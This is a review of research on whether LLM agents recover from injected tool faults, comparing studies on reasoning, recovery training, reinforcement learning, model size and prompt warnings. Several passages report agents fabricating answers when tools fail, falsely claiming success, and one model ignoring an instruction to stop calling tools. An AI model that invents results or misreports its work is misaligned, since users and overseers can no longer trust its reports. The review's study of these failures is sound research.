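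It is unclear how much of this result is recovery. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even when that total is wrong. Suppose the true total is 40, the altered history gives 47, and the next word is worth −5. An answer of 42 counts as correct, although the true total is now 35. Stable accuracy therefore shows that thinking models made no extra mistakes, but not that they repaired the old ones. However, Sinha and colleagues found no references to earlier answers in the models' thinking, which suggests that the models rebuilt the total from the words and would have answered 35.

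A further test gives some reason to doubt that training for reasoning has improved recovery. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. The thinking models improved very little and often failed at the check, sometimes because of arithmetic errors.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, directly tested whether a model corrects an old value, but only with thinking switched off. Qwen3-8B had to number the records in a ledger, adding one each time. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's own lines to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model could have counted the records again, but the task asked it to carry the previous value forward. When Serval added the correct count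 before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step.

Self-conditioning may also contribute to failures in more realistic agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, which simulates shopping, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. The estimates are loose because the search included any run in which earlier errors had led to a poor plan or a wrong judgment of progress.

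Reasoning can also help agents finish long tasks without improving recovery at all, simply by preventing mistakes. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects an error, half of its runs will be free of mistakes up to this number of steps:

**H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)**

H, the number of steps at which a model's chance of having made no error falls to 50 percent, is 69 at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four numbers in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. A benchmark that reports only completed tasks would show a large improvement for R1 even if R1 never recovered from an error.

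### What happens without written reasoning

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their tests of file, database and web tools with the four agents acting without written reasoning. The agents answered correctly in 45.5 percent of faulted runs, compared with 45.6 percent when they reasoned in writing. But fabricated answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, so the share of runs in which the agents admitted failure must have fallen from 37.1 to about 29 percent. Written reasoning made these agents more likely to admit failure but did not help them recover more often.

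Fabrication rose for every agent and every type of fault, including from 38 to 52 percent with truncated data and from 16 to 28 percent with malformed output. Kaynar and colleagues think that an agent that writes out its reasoning has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it, though agents that did so still fabricated 38 percent of the time with truncated data.

This experiment tested written reasoning rather than training for reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues describe only one of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4, as a reasoning model. It had the best results overall but fabricated an answer in 27.2 percent of its runs with truncated data.

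DeepSeek-V4 also did much better when it could repair the fault itself. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted their ban on changing file permissions for the 24 tasks in which a file denied access, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2 percent. Reasoning training may have contributed to the difference, but the two models also differ in size and age, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

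### Reasoning models and their siblings

A better test of reasoning training compares models from the same family. Kraishan compared three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and standard versions of Qwen3. Matching runs on the same task with the same fault produced 450 pairs of runs. The table lists the reasoning model's rate first.

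| Family | Noticed a problem | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Across all pairs, reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, which could be due to chance. The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 9.3 points to a gain of 4.5, so the data do not rule out a modest benefit but give no sign of a large one.

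Kraishan suggests that extra thinking may help a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a result. The way Kraishan measured noticing could also explain part of the pattern. A reasoning model might have noticed the fault while thinking and changed its call without mentioning the fault in the message the judge read.

A change of action is not always an improvement. The best response to a temporary timeout is usually to repeat the call, which counts as no change in this study. Switching to another tool would count as a change of plan even if it wasted a step.

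Reasoning models also had little room to do better in the recovery test, because there is little to recover when a fault does almost no harm, and only a missing tool had clearly changed the final state.

The results also depend heavily on one family, Qwen, which shows the only clear difference in how often models changed their next action and the strongest difference in noticing faults. Claude's difference in noticing faults was no longer statistically reliable when Kraishan analysed all its faulted runs instead of only the matched pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had a separate handicap because, in an average of 1.8 turns per run, it wrote a tool call as ordinary text, which the software did not run.

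### Why the evidence on reasoning differs

Differences in the faults may explain much of the disagreement. Sinha and colleagues filled the history with wrong answers that looked like the model's own. A model that works through each turn from scratch can ignore those answers and still do the sum, because the prompt contains every word and number it needs. In Kraishan's tests, the fault came from a tool whose output the agent had to use. Working from scratch does not protect an agent from a false fuel reading it has just received, unless it checks the reading against something else or requests it again.

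The two studies also compared different amounts of reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues compared agents that wrote out their reasoning with agents that wrote none. Kraishan told all six models to work step by step, so even the models without reasoning training could reason in writing between tool calls. The two results would be compatible if a little reasoning prevents many made-up answers and further reasoning helps less. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Kraishan compared the final state of the environment and did not measure fabrication.

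The thinking budget in Kraishan's study may have been too small for reasoning to show a benefit. The reasoning models could use 2,048 tokens for thinking, and runs were cut off after 15 tool calls, a limit that 27 percent of all runs reached. With more thinking, a model might have checked more results, or it might have used the extra tokens on the wrong explanation, as reasoning models did with unhelpful passages in the mathematical tests. Kraishan did not vary the budget, so we don't know whether a larger one would have helped.

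All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and three pairs are too few to show how reasoning training affects recovery in general. Tsui found that reasoning models did much better than non-reasoning models on errors inserted into mathematical solutions. But reasoning training alone does not make an agent robust. When tools often failed, the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, on retail tasks fell by more than two thirds from its level without injected faults.

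### Training on examples of recovery

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents directly on faults. They took recorded runs from ToolBench, a collection of tool-calling tasks, and added failures based on a published list of seven common types. They cut each run off at the failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovers. This produced more than 50,000 training examples.

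They used these to fine-tune four models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and AM-Thinking V1. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the text of good runs. Vuddanti and colleagues added a second term that counts the recovery steps again, with a weight λ:

**total loss = loss on successful runs + λ × loss on recovery steps**

The resulting agent also receives help while it runs. When a tool fails, software finds the most similar case in a table of more than 55 known failures and gives the agent the recommended response. For an internal server error, the recommendation is to retry with increasing pauses and give up after three or four attempts. For a denied permission, it is to stop and report the problem without retrying.

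The recovery rate is the share of failures the agent recovered from, as judged by GPT-5. Gemma's rose from 23.75 percent without training to 89.68 percent with training and the lookup table (the abstract also gives 89.86 percent). Across the four models, recovery rates rose from 22–50 percent to 80–96 percent. The trained agents also falsely claimed success less often. Untrained Gemma did so in 71 percent of failures and the full system in 17 percent.

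Most of the comparison depends on which kind of help the agent received. The next table averages the four models on the main test.

| Version of the agent | Failures recovered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 33% | 33% |
| Trained on successful runs | 42% | 55% |
| Trained on recoveries, no lookup | 66% | 59% |
| A second model and a list of recovery actions | 78% | 69% |
| Trained on recoveries, with lookup | 90% | 79% |

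Without the lookup table, training on recoveries still doubled the average recovery rate, from 33 to 66 percent. But in all four model families, the agents in the fourth row recovered more often than the trained agents did without the table. They used a version of CRITIC, an earlier method in which a second model looks for errors after each tool call. Vuddanti and colleagues adapted it to direct the agent to a prepared list of recovery actions. Knowing the recommended response to each error therefore accounts for a large part of PALADIN's success.

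Training on successful runs alone raised task completion from 33 to 55 percent, and training on recoveries raised it to 59 percent without the lookup table. That four-point difference is far smaller than the 24-point difference in recovery rates between the same two versions. Llama and Gemma even completed slightly fewer tasks after training on recoveries than after training on successful runs. Vuddanti and colleagues give two figures for Gemma's task completion with the full system, 78.4 and 87.4 percent, and the table uses the lower one.

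Vuddanti and colleagues write that PALADIN keeps 95.2 percent of its recovery performance on tools it has not seen. They tested generalisation on unused ToolBench tasks and errors missing from the lookup table. However, the recovery rates they report for unseen errors are the same as those for the main test in all four models, so they may not be separate measurements. A second test, on tasks from another collection, gives better evidence. Recovery ranged from 73 to 93 percent, 2 to 6 points lower than on the main test.

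Even that test shared much with the training. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries the models learned from, simulated the tools and graded the results against a list of expected responses. Such a grader gives an advantage to a model trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries. The tasks were also short. Vuddanti and colleagues' efficiency score implies that Gemma took an average of about two steps per task before training and three afterwards. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a fault it discovers after dozens of steps.

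### Reinforcement learning with faults

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, using rewards based on the outcome, so nobody has to write out the correct recovery. Chen and colleagues applied it to BENCH2ROBUST, their benchmark with frequent random tool failures. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-8B on 937 retail tasks and tested them on 402 others.

An attempt earned the full reward of 1 if it completed the task within 12 steps, and less if it took longer. A failed attempt could earn up to 0.3, in proportion to how many of the required actions it included. Without this partial credit, 38 percent of the training tasks gave the same reward on every attempt, which left the model nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues also reduced the reward for repeated calls, and gave none if the agent made the same call four or more times.

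The untrained models rarely recovered, so their attempts contained few successes to reinforce. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the models a memory of useful recovery strategies during training, then removed it for one set of tests to see what the models had learned to do without it.

| Agent, tested without the memory | Clean runs | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
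| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.8% | 37.4% | 42.2% |

Training raised the share of tasks the smaller model completed under faults by 6.3 percentage points with the original tools and by 6.9 points with five extra tools that offered other routes. Its completion rate without faults hardly changed, so the gain probably reflects better handling of faults. With the original tools, its completion rate under faults rose from 31 to 41 percent of its rate without faults. Faults had lowered the untrained model's rate by 44 points, though, and training recovered only about a seventh of that loss. The larger model's completion rate under faults rose by 4.1 points with the original tools and 2.8 points with the extra tools, while its rate without faults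 fell by 1.5 points.

Training on the tasks alone was not enough. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model with ordinary fine-tuning or a standard form of reinforcement learning, its success rate under faults stayed within one point of the untrained model's with the original tools and fell about two points below it with the extra tools. These results include the 937 tasks used for training, where a gain should have been easiest to find. The memory seems to have mattered because it led to successful recoveries that the model could learn from.

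The benefit of training also varied by fault. With the memory available both before and after, training added 12.5 points on runs where a tool's expected inputs changed, 10.5 on runs with false values, and 10.2 on runs with refused authorization. It added only 5.6 points with timeouts and 1.0 with malformed responses, for which the memory had already helped a great deal. A modest average gain can therefore include a larger gain on silent errors, which simple retry rules do not catch.

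Little of the gain carried over to other kinds of task. Without further training or the memory, the smaller model improved by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a function-calling test. The change on telecom tasks was within the noise. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so a second training run might give a somewhat different result.

Other researchers have varied which errors a model learns from. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a loop that starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on tool calls, rewarding correct format, correct function and efficiency, then analyses the model's own errors and uses them for corrective training. These errors should resemble those the model actually makes, whereas injected faults may not. Chen and colleagues describe two other recent methods. NoisyAgent gradually adds noise during reinforcement learning. RobustBench-TC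 trains on other kinds of disturbance and uses failed tool responses only for testing.

### Why the reported gains differ so much

Gemma's gain of 66 points and Qwen's gains of 6 to 7 points are on different measures: Vuddanti and colleagues count failures from which the agent recovered, while Chen and colleagues count completed tasks. An agent that stops when it is denied permission follows the response recommended in PALADIN's table, but it would score zero in Chen and colleagues' test. An agent can also recover from one failure and still get the rest of the task wrong.

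Runtime help widens the gap, because PALADIN's headline figure includes the lookup table, whereas Qwen's gains of 6.3 and 6.9 points exclude the memory. Without that help, the difference in task completion nearly disappears. Training on recoveries gave PALADIN's agents about 4 points more than training on successful runs, which is close to the improvement Chen and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and faults all differ.

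PALADIN's untrained models also started lower, completing only a third of the tasks on average. Training on successful runs added 22 points without teaching them anything specific about recovery. Bu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues likewise found that part of the apparent gain from recovery training in computer use came from ordinary examples. Qwen3-4B-Thinking already completed 64 percent of the retail tasks when nothing went wrong, so it had less to gain from general practice with tools. PALADIN's main results do not separate clean runs from faulted ones, so it is impossible to calculate how much of their clean success the trained agents retained.

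In both studies, the test faults were similar to the training faults. Chen and colleagues kept the test tasks separate but used the same nine kinds of failure. PALADIN's main test used failures from the same dataset as its training. An agent can often work out the right response almost entirely from an error message, and one that has learned to wait after a server error can apply that rule to any tool. But it has to know what the result should have looked like to recognise a false price or a missing order, and a rule learned on tasks for one shop may not help with tasks for an airline.

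## Do larger and newer models recover more often?

Larger and newer models usually complete more tasks when faults are injected, but they also complete more tasks without faults. Whether they lose a smaller share of their success to faults depends on the benchmark. On one set of retail tasks, the largest of three Qwen3 models kept 73 percent of its fault-free success rate, and the smallest kept 42 percent. On tasks that required sequences of function calls, the largest kept 44 percent and the smallest kept 56 percent.

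A rise in success under faults is therefore weak evidence that a model handles faults better. The effects of model size and release date are also hard to separate, because a new model often differs from the previous one in size, training data and training method.

### The size trend in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues argue that recovery improves much more slowly with size than ordinary task completion does. They took the six open-weight models they had tested on ToolMaze and fitted a line of this form to the results:

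**score = a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)**

Each tenfold increase in parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) came with a gain, *b*, of 17.85 percentage points in success in clean runs and 4.88 in the recovery rate, so clean success grew 3.66 times as fast. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery doesn't come automatically with scale and may need separate training.

The table lists the six models. The first four columns of results use the standard prompt, and the last uses the prompt that warned about tool failures. Success under faults and recovery are averages over the four kinds of fault. Both measures give credit for stopping when no route remains.

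| Model | Clean success | Success under faults | Retained share | Recovery | Recovery with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 16.9% | 40% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.5% | 16.9% | 41% | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.0% | 16.6% | 40% | 29.6% | 35.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 19.0% | 34% | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 31.1% | 45% | 36.7% | 47.3% |
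| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 27.3% | 36% | 30.4% | 37.0% |

GLM-5.1 completed more tasks with injected faults than any of the Qwen models because it is better at the tasks even without faults. The faults reduced its success rate by a larger proportion than they reduced the Qwen models' rates.

The two Qwen3.5 models are the best test of size, because they belong to the same generation of the same family. The larger has about 11 times as many parameters. According to the fitted lines, that should add about 19 points to clean success and 5 points to recovery. With the standard prompt, the actual differences were 0.5 and 0.1 points. With the warning in the prompt, recovery was 3.2 points higher for the larger model, but Qwen3.6-27B, a later and much smaller model, did just as well. Most of the trend must therefore come from differences between families, which differ in training as well as size.

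One model also strongly influences the recovery line. With the warning, five of the six models recovered from between 27 and 37 percent of faults, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did clearly better. Zhu and colleagues don't state which prompt they used for the fit or how uncertain the two slopes are. With 400 tasks, chance could move a clean success rate near 42 percent up or down by about five points.

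Measuring a model's size by its total parameters is also debatable, because several recent models use only some of them for each word or part of a word they process. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion, so plotting the parameters in use instead would move it from the smallest of the three to the largest.

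The recovery rate also had less room to rise. It averages four kinds of fault. On the two silent kinds, the six models mostly recovered less than a fifth of the time, even with the warning. On transient explicit faults, four of the six already recovered at least 80 percent of the time. Because the average includes these very hard and fairly easy cases, it can stay almost flat while a model improves on the cases in between. The six models also averaged only 30 to 36 percent in recovery, depending on the prompt, compared with 55 percent in clean runs. Relative to those averages, clean success grew about 2 to 2.4 times as fast as recovery, rather than 3.66 times.

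Results from six models by four developers can't establish how much more slowly recovery grows than task ability, or whether size is the cause. They also don't show that recovery keeps pace with task ability.

### Different tasks give different answers

In BENCH2ROBUST, Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the same tasks, with and without frequent random tool failures. Each cell in the table gives success in clean runs, success under faults with the original tools, and the retained share, which is the second figure divided by the first.

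| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 original retail tasks | 41.2% → 17.5% (42%) | 43.0% → 21.1% (49%) | 57.9% → 42.1% (73%) |
| 473 further retail tasks | 67.0% → 41.9% (63%) | 70.2% → 49.1% (70%) | 72.7% → 58.8% (81%) |
| 114 telecom tasks | 25.4% → 21.1% (83%) | 21.1% → 16.7% (79%) | 36.8% → 25.4% (69%) |
| 200 multi-turn function-calling tasks | 26.0% → 14.5% (56%) | 39.5% → 19.0% (48%) | 59.5% → 26.0% (44%) |

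In retail, the larger models completed more tasks under faults and kept a larger share of their clean success. In function calling, success under faults also rose with size, from 14.5 to 26.0 percent, but clean success rose faster, so the largest model lost 33.5 points to faults while the smallest lost 11.5. Larger models therefore look better here on success under faults but worse on points lost.

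A larger model can keep a smaller share of its clean success under faults even if it is no worse at recovering. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark need two tool calls and half need six, and that when faults are injected, two models each get past any given call 90 percent of the time. The small model can solve only the short tasks, so it keeps 81 percent of its clean success (0.9²). The large model can solve both kinds, and it keeps 81 percent on the short tasks but 53 percent on the long ones (0.9⁶), or 67 percent overall. Its share is lower because it can also solve the long tasks, which have more calls where it can fail. Something similar may have happened in the function-calling tests, but this can't be confirmed from the published averages.

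Chen and colleagues warn against reading a scaling law into their results, because the task structure and the model variants differ. They also estimate that chance accounts for differences of about 5 to 7 points on the sets with 50 to 114 tasks. A 6-point change in success under faults would move Qwen3-8B's retained share on the original retail tasks from 42 percent to 28 or 57 percent. Even 57 percent is well below the 73 percent for Qwen3-235B, and the larger retail set shows the same rise, so size probably did help on retail tasks. The decline in function calling is less certain, because with 200 tasks, chance could move Qwen3-8B's success under faults by about 5 points, which would change its retained share by almost 20 points. Still, the improvement in retail didn't carry over to function calling.

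Models with nearly equal clean scores can also differ greatly under faults. On the original retail tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed 56.1 percent in clean runs and Qwen3-235B completed 57.9 percent. With faults, the smaller model completed 15.8 percent and the larger one 42.1 percent. Size may explain this gap, but the smaller model is also a reasoning model with different training.

MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7 differed almost as much. MiniMax-M2.5 completed 64.9 percent of those retail tasks without faults and 56.1 percent with them, keeping 86 percent of its fault-free success rate. GLM-4.7 fell from 60.5 to 29.8 percent, keeping 49 percent. The two developers ranked in the opposite order on ToolMaze, where MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest recovery rate of the six open-weight models and GLM-5.1 had the second highest. These are later versions of both models, so the reversal could come from the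 new versions or from the tasks. Either way, a model family's good result on one benchmark is a poor guide to how its next version will do on another.

### Is there a law of recovery that holds at every size?

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim that the ability to recover is "not an artifact of model scale or architecture". Both also worked on PALADIN, the system that trains agents on examples of recovery, and they tested models from the same four families. Their recovery rates nevertheless rise with size:

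| Model | Parameters | Recovery rate | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 88.5% | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 92.4% | 0.797 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 94.7% | 0.814 |
| Thinking V1 | 32 billion | 96.0% | 0.823 |

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu themselves write that scaling improves recovery. What they claim stays constant is a relationship between an agent's efficiency and its regret. Regret is the extra loss an agent suffers compared with the best possible agent facing the same faults, where the loss counts unresolved failures and the tokens spent. They calculate efficiency and predicted regret as follows:

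**efficiency = recovery rate ÷ (1 + 0.5 × C)**

**predicted regret = 10 × (1 − efficiency)**

*C* is a run's token use as a fraction of the highest use observed. The factor of 10 is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), because each step has nine tenths of the weight of the one before. For example, an agent that recovers in 90 percent of runs with a *C* of 0.4 has an efficiency of 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 0.75, and a predicted regret of 2.5.

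A law of this kind could hold at every size even if larger models recovered more often; they would just have higher efficiency and lower regret. So if the headline claim is read as being about how often agents recover, it goes beyond the law and conflicts with the recovery rates in the table.

The evidence for the law also has gaps. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu compare predicted with observed regret for five recovery methods, and the values agree to within about 4 percent. But they list only predicted regret for the different model sizes. Those predictions are calculated from efficiency using the law's formula, so they can't test whether observed regret follows the law as model size changes.

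The best possible agent is unknown, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against whichever tested method had the lowest loss for a given model and benchmark. Compared with itself, that method should have a regret of about zero. Yet the lowest observed regret among the five methods is 1.87, almost exactly the 1.86 that the formula predicts. They acknowledge that the shared reference may account for part of this close agreement, and they haven't repeated the test with a much stronger or weaker reference.

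Their results are more useful for comparing the effects of size and training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen recovered 38.2 percent of the time without any recovery method, and 94.7 percent with a system that combines training on recovery examples with a search for similar past failures. That gain of 56.5 points is far larger than the 7.5-point difference between the smallest and largest models in the table. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of size, because all four models recover close to 100 percent of the time. The failure rate fell from 11.5 percent for the smallest model to 4.0 percent for the largest, a reduction of almost two thirds. But each model comes from a different family, so size is again only one of several possible reasons for the difference. All four have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say that the law is untested on the leading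 closed models.

### Two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison by release date. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The models attempted 165 questions from the general-assistant benchmark GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded another 24 airline tasks in which earlier research had found errors.

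Accuracy rose steadily over those two years on both benchmarks, but fault robustness (the retained share, capped at 1) differed little between models. It was close to 1 for most models on the airline tasks and high on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models recover reliably from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses, although they note that their tests cover only some of the disruptions agents encounter in use.

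Taken at face value, this would mean that agents had largely solved recovery from such faults, which is hard to reconcile with the losses in ToolMaze and BENCH2ROBUST. A likelier explanation lies in how the faults reached the agents. Rabanser and colleagues set the fault probability at 20 percent for each call, but the code printed in their appendix doesn't pass every fault on. When a fault is triggered, the software first makes up to three simulated attempts to recover, with success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. If any attempt succeeds, the agent receives the normal result. It sees the fault only if all three fail:

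**0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105**

If the code ran as printed, only 10.5 percent of triggered faults reached the agent, or 2.1 percent of all calls. In the code, the software makes these attempts before the agent receives anything, although the accompanying description attributes them to the agent.

With so few faults, even an agent with no ability to recover would score well. Suppose it makes ten calls per task and fails every task in which a fault occurs. It would keep 0.979¹⁰, or 81 percent, of its fault-free success rate. With five calls per task, it would keep 90 percent. If all ten calls carried the full 20 percent risk, it would keep 11 percent.

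The faults that reached the agents were also mostly easy to handle. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors made up 90 percent of the mix, and all of these produce a visible error. Each repeated call was a fresh draw with a 97.9 percent chance of a normal result. The test therefore included very few silent faults and no tool that stayed broken for the whole run.

This design would give both old and new models high scores whether or not recovery had improved. Rabanser and colleagues also report that robustness generally improves with model size and that it rose over time on GAIA, but their robustness score averages fault robustness with tolerance for changed data formats and reworded instructions. The models differed most in their response to reworded instructions, so much of the improvement may be unrelated to fault recovery.

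A better test of whether newer models recover more often would give an old and a new model from the same developer identical faults, hard enough that their recovery rates could differ. The Limbo results quoted by Liu and colleagues come close. GPT-6 Astra duplicated late actions much less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results cover only one kind of fault. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6-Sol on inherited wrong patches but didn't test an earlier GPT model on the same tasks, so its retained share can't show progress over time.

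Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor the three studies of model size tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These models may well recover more often than their predecessors, but the trends measured on older models are too uncertain to predict by how much.

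## Do warnings, reflection and verification raise recovery?

Warnings, advice, answer checks and stored knowledge about tools have each raised recovery in at least one test. The one direct comparison of self-reflection found no benefit. Interventions usually helped most when they gave the agent something it lacked, such as the name of another tool with the same data. General instructions to check results or be honest did little for agents that had not noticed a problem.

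In these methods, the scaffold adds text to the prompt, sends a message after a failure, or checks the answer before the user sees it, all without changing the model.

### Warnings in the prompt

ToolMaze's standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and to take every fact from a tool. For the warning prompt, Zhu and colleagues added four things:

- a warning that tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data
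- a hint that other combinations of tools may do the same job
- an instruction to consider whether each output is usable, with the expected fields, reasonable values and the right types
- an instruction to stop and report the problem if no tool can do a required step

The prompt contains no direct instruction to retry, but its sample message for an abandoned task refers to data still corrupted "after retry".

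Zhu and colleagues summarise the effect with a composite score:

**score = (task success + recovery rate + (100 − recovery cost)) ÷ 3**

Recovery cost rises with unnecessary tool calls and reaches 100 if the agent fails the task. Zhu and colleagues write that the warning raised the score by 1.5 to 20.8 points, but their results show a gain of only 1.0 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, from 32.2 to 53.0.

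The composite does not show where the gains came from. The table shows, for five of the nine models, the share of 400 tasks completed with the standard prompt and with the warning.

| Model | Explicit, transient | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% → 65.3% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% → 75.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
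| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% → 66.3% | 8.0% → 14.8% | 8.5% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.3% → 48.8% | 3.3% → 9.5% | 2.3% → 6.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.5% → 44.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |

Some of the gain on permanent faults could come from agents following the new instruction to stop, which ToolMaze counts as success when no route remains. The silent transient faults are the most informative because stopping does not count as success when a retry would have worked, so Gemini and Claude must have found a way past the bad data much more often. Even so, Gemini's success rate on these faults was more than a third below the 68.8 percent listed for clean tasks with the warning prompt.

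In Kraishan's tests, by contrast, a one-line instruction to check each tool result made no measurable difference. It lacked the ToolMaze prompt's warning that the data might be bad, its description of what bad data looks like and its suggestions for what to do about it.

The tasks also differed. Common sense was enough to detect ToolMaze's silent faults, while many of Kraishan's false values looked plausible. Kraishan's silent faults also barely changed the final state used to measure recovery, so better checking could do little to improve measured recovery. Because both the wording and the tasks differed, the two results do not show which mattered more.

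Kaynar and colleagues tested a warning about the agent's own conduct, a clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. Across their four agents, fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, while correct answers hardly changed (45.6 to 44.9 percent). Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent when the system denied permission and from 13 to 7 percent when it required a login. With truncated data, it was 38 percent without the clause and 40 percent with it. The clause may not help there because an agent that adds up half a dataset, believing it has every row, is not knowingly inventing a number.

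### Reflection after a failure

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) compared two common scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, the agent repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reflects on a failure and revises its approach.

The test had 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old. About 17.5 percent of tool calls returned a fault, such as a timeout, a rate limit or a partial response. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9 percent) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3 percent). ReAct agents made an average of 1.2 additional tool calls per fault, and Reflexion agents made 1.8.

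The sample is too small to establish Gupta's conclusion that ReAct, the simpler scaffold, is more robust. Even if every fault were independent, a 95 percent interval for the 13.6-point difference would run from about 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 in ReAct's. The tasks were also easy. Without faults or reworded instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed nearly all of them in both scaffolds, so the study can't show what reflection does on problems that need a new plan.

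Still, the result is plausible. Reflection gives the agent a chance to choose a different action when a retry would have been enough, and it adds no evidence about what went wrong. Kaynar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that tried to correct themselves without outside evidence often made their answers worse.

In a separate comparison of fault types, agents completed the fewest runs when the only faults were rate limits, finishing 75 of 80, compared with 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. A difference of two runs is too small to rank the fault types, but Gupta noticed that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate limit instead of retrying.

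### Where the message appears

An agent may respond differently to the same information depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. It used three kinds of error, each with a different correct response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, change the call if the error names a wrong input, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

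Left alone, many models did badly. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's output, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Woo and colleagues then added one sentence of guidance, such as a statement that the failure was temporary and a retry should work, and varied its position:

- at the end of the tool's output
- in a note attached to the user's earlier request, with the failed call and its result removed from the history
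- in a new user message after the failed call, with the history left intact

In four of the six models in the first study, the note attached to the user's request led to more correct actions than the same guidance in the tool's output. But the note also made Llama 3.1 8B keep calling tools after errors it could not fix. Even when explicitly told to call no more tools, the model failed to stop correctly in all 60 attempts. When a new user message followed the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60.

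The larger Llama 3.3 70B behaved the same way, stopping correctly in 95 percent of cases with no intervention, 2 percent when the failed call was removed from its history, and 100 percent with the new message. Excluding the Llama models, the second and third positions differed by no more than 0.2 points on average, so this evidence does not show that one position is best for every model.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. With the new message, Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct next action in 57.8 percent of 90 cases, compared with about 23 percent when it saw only the original error. The guidance in the new message already states the right kind of action, so these figures measure how well a model follows a hint.

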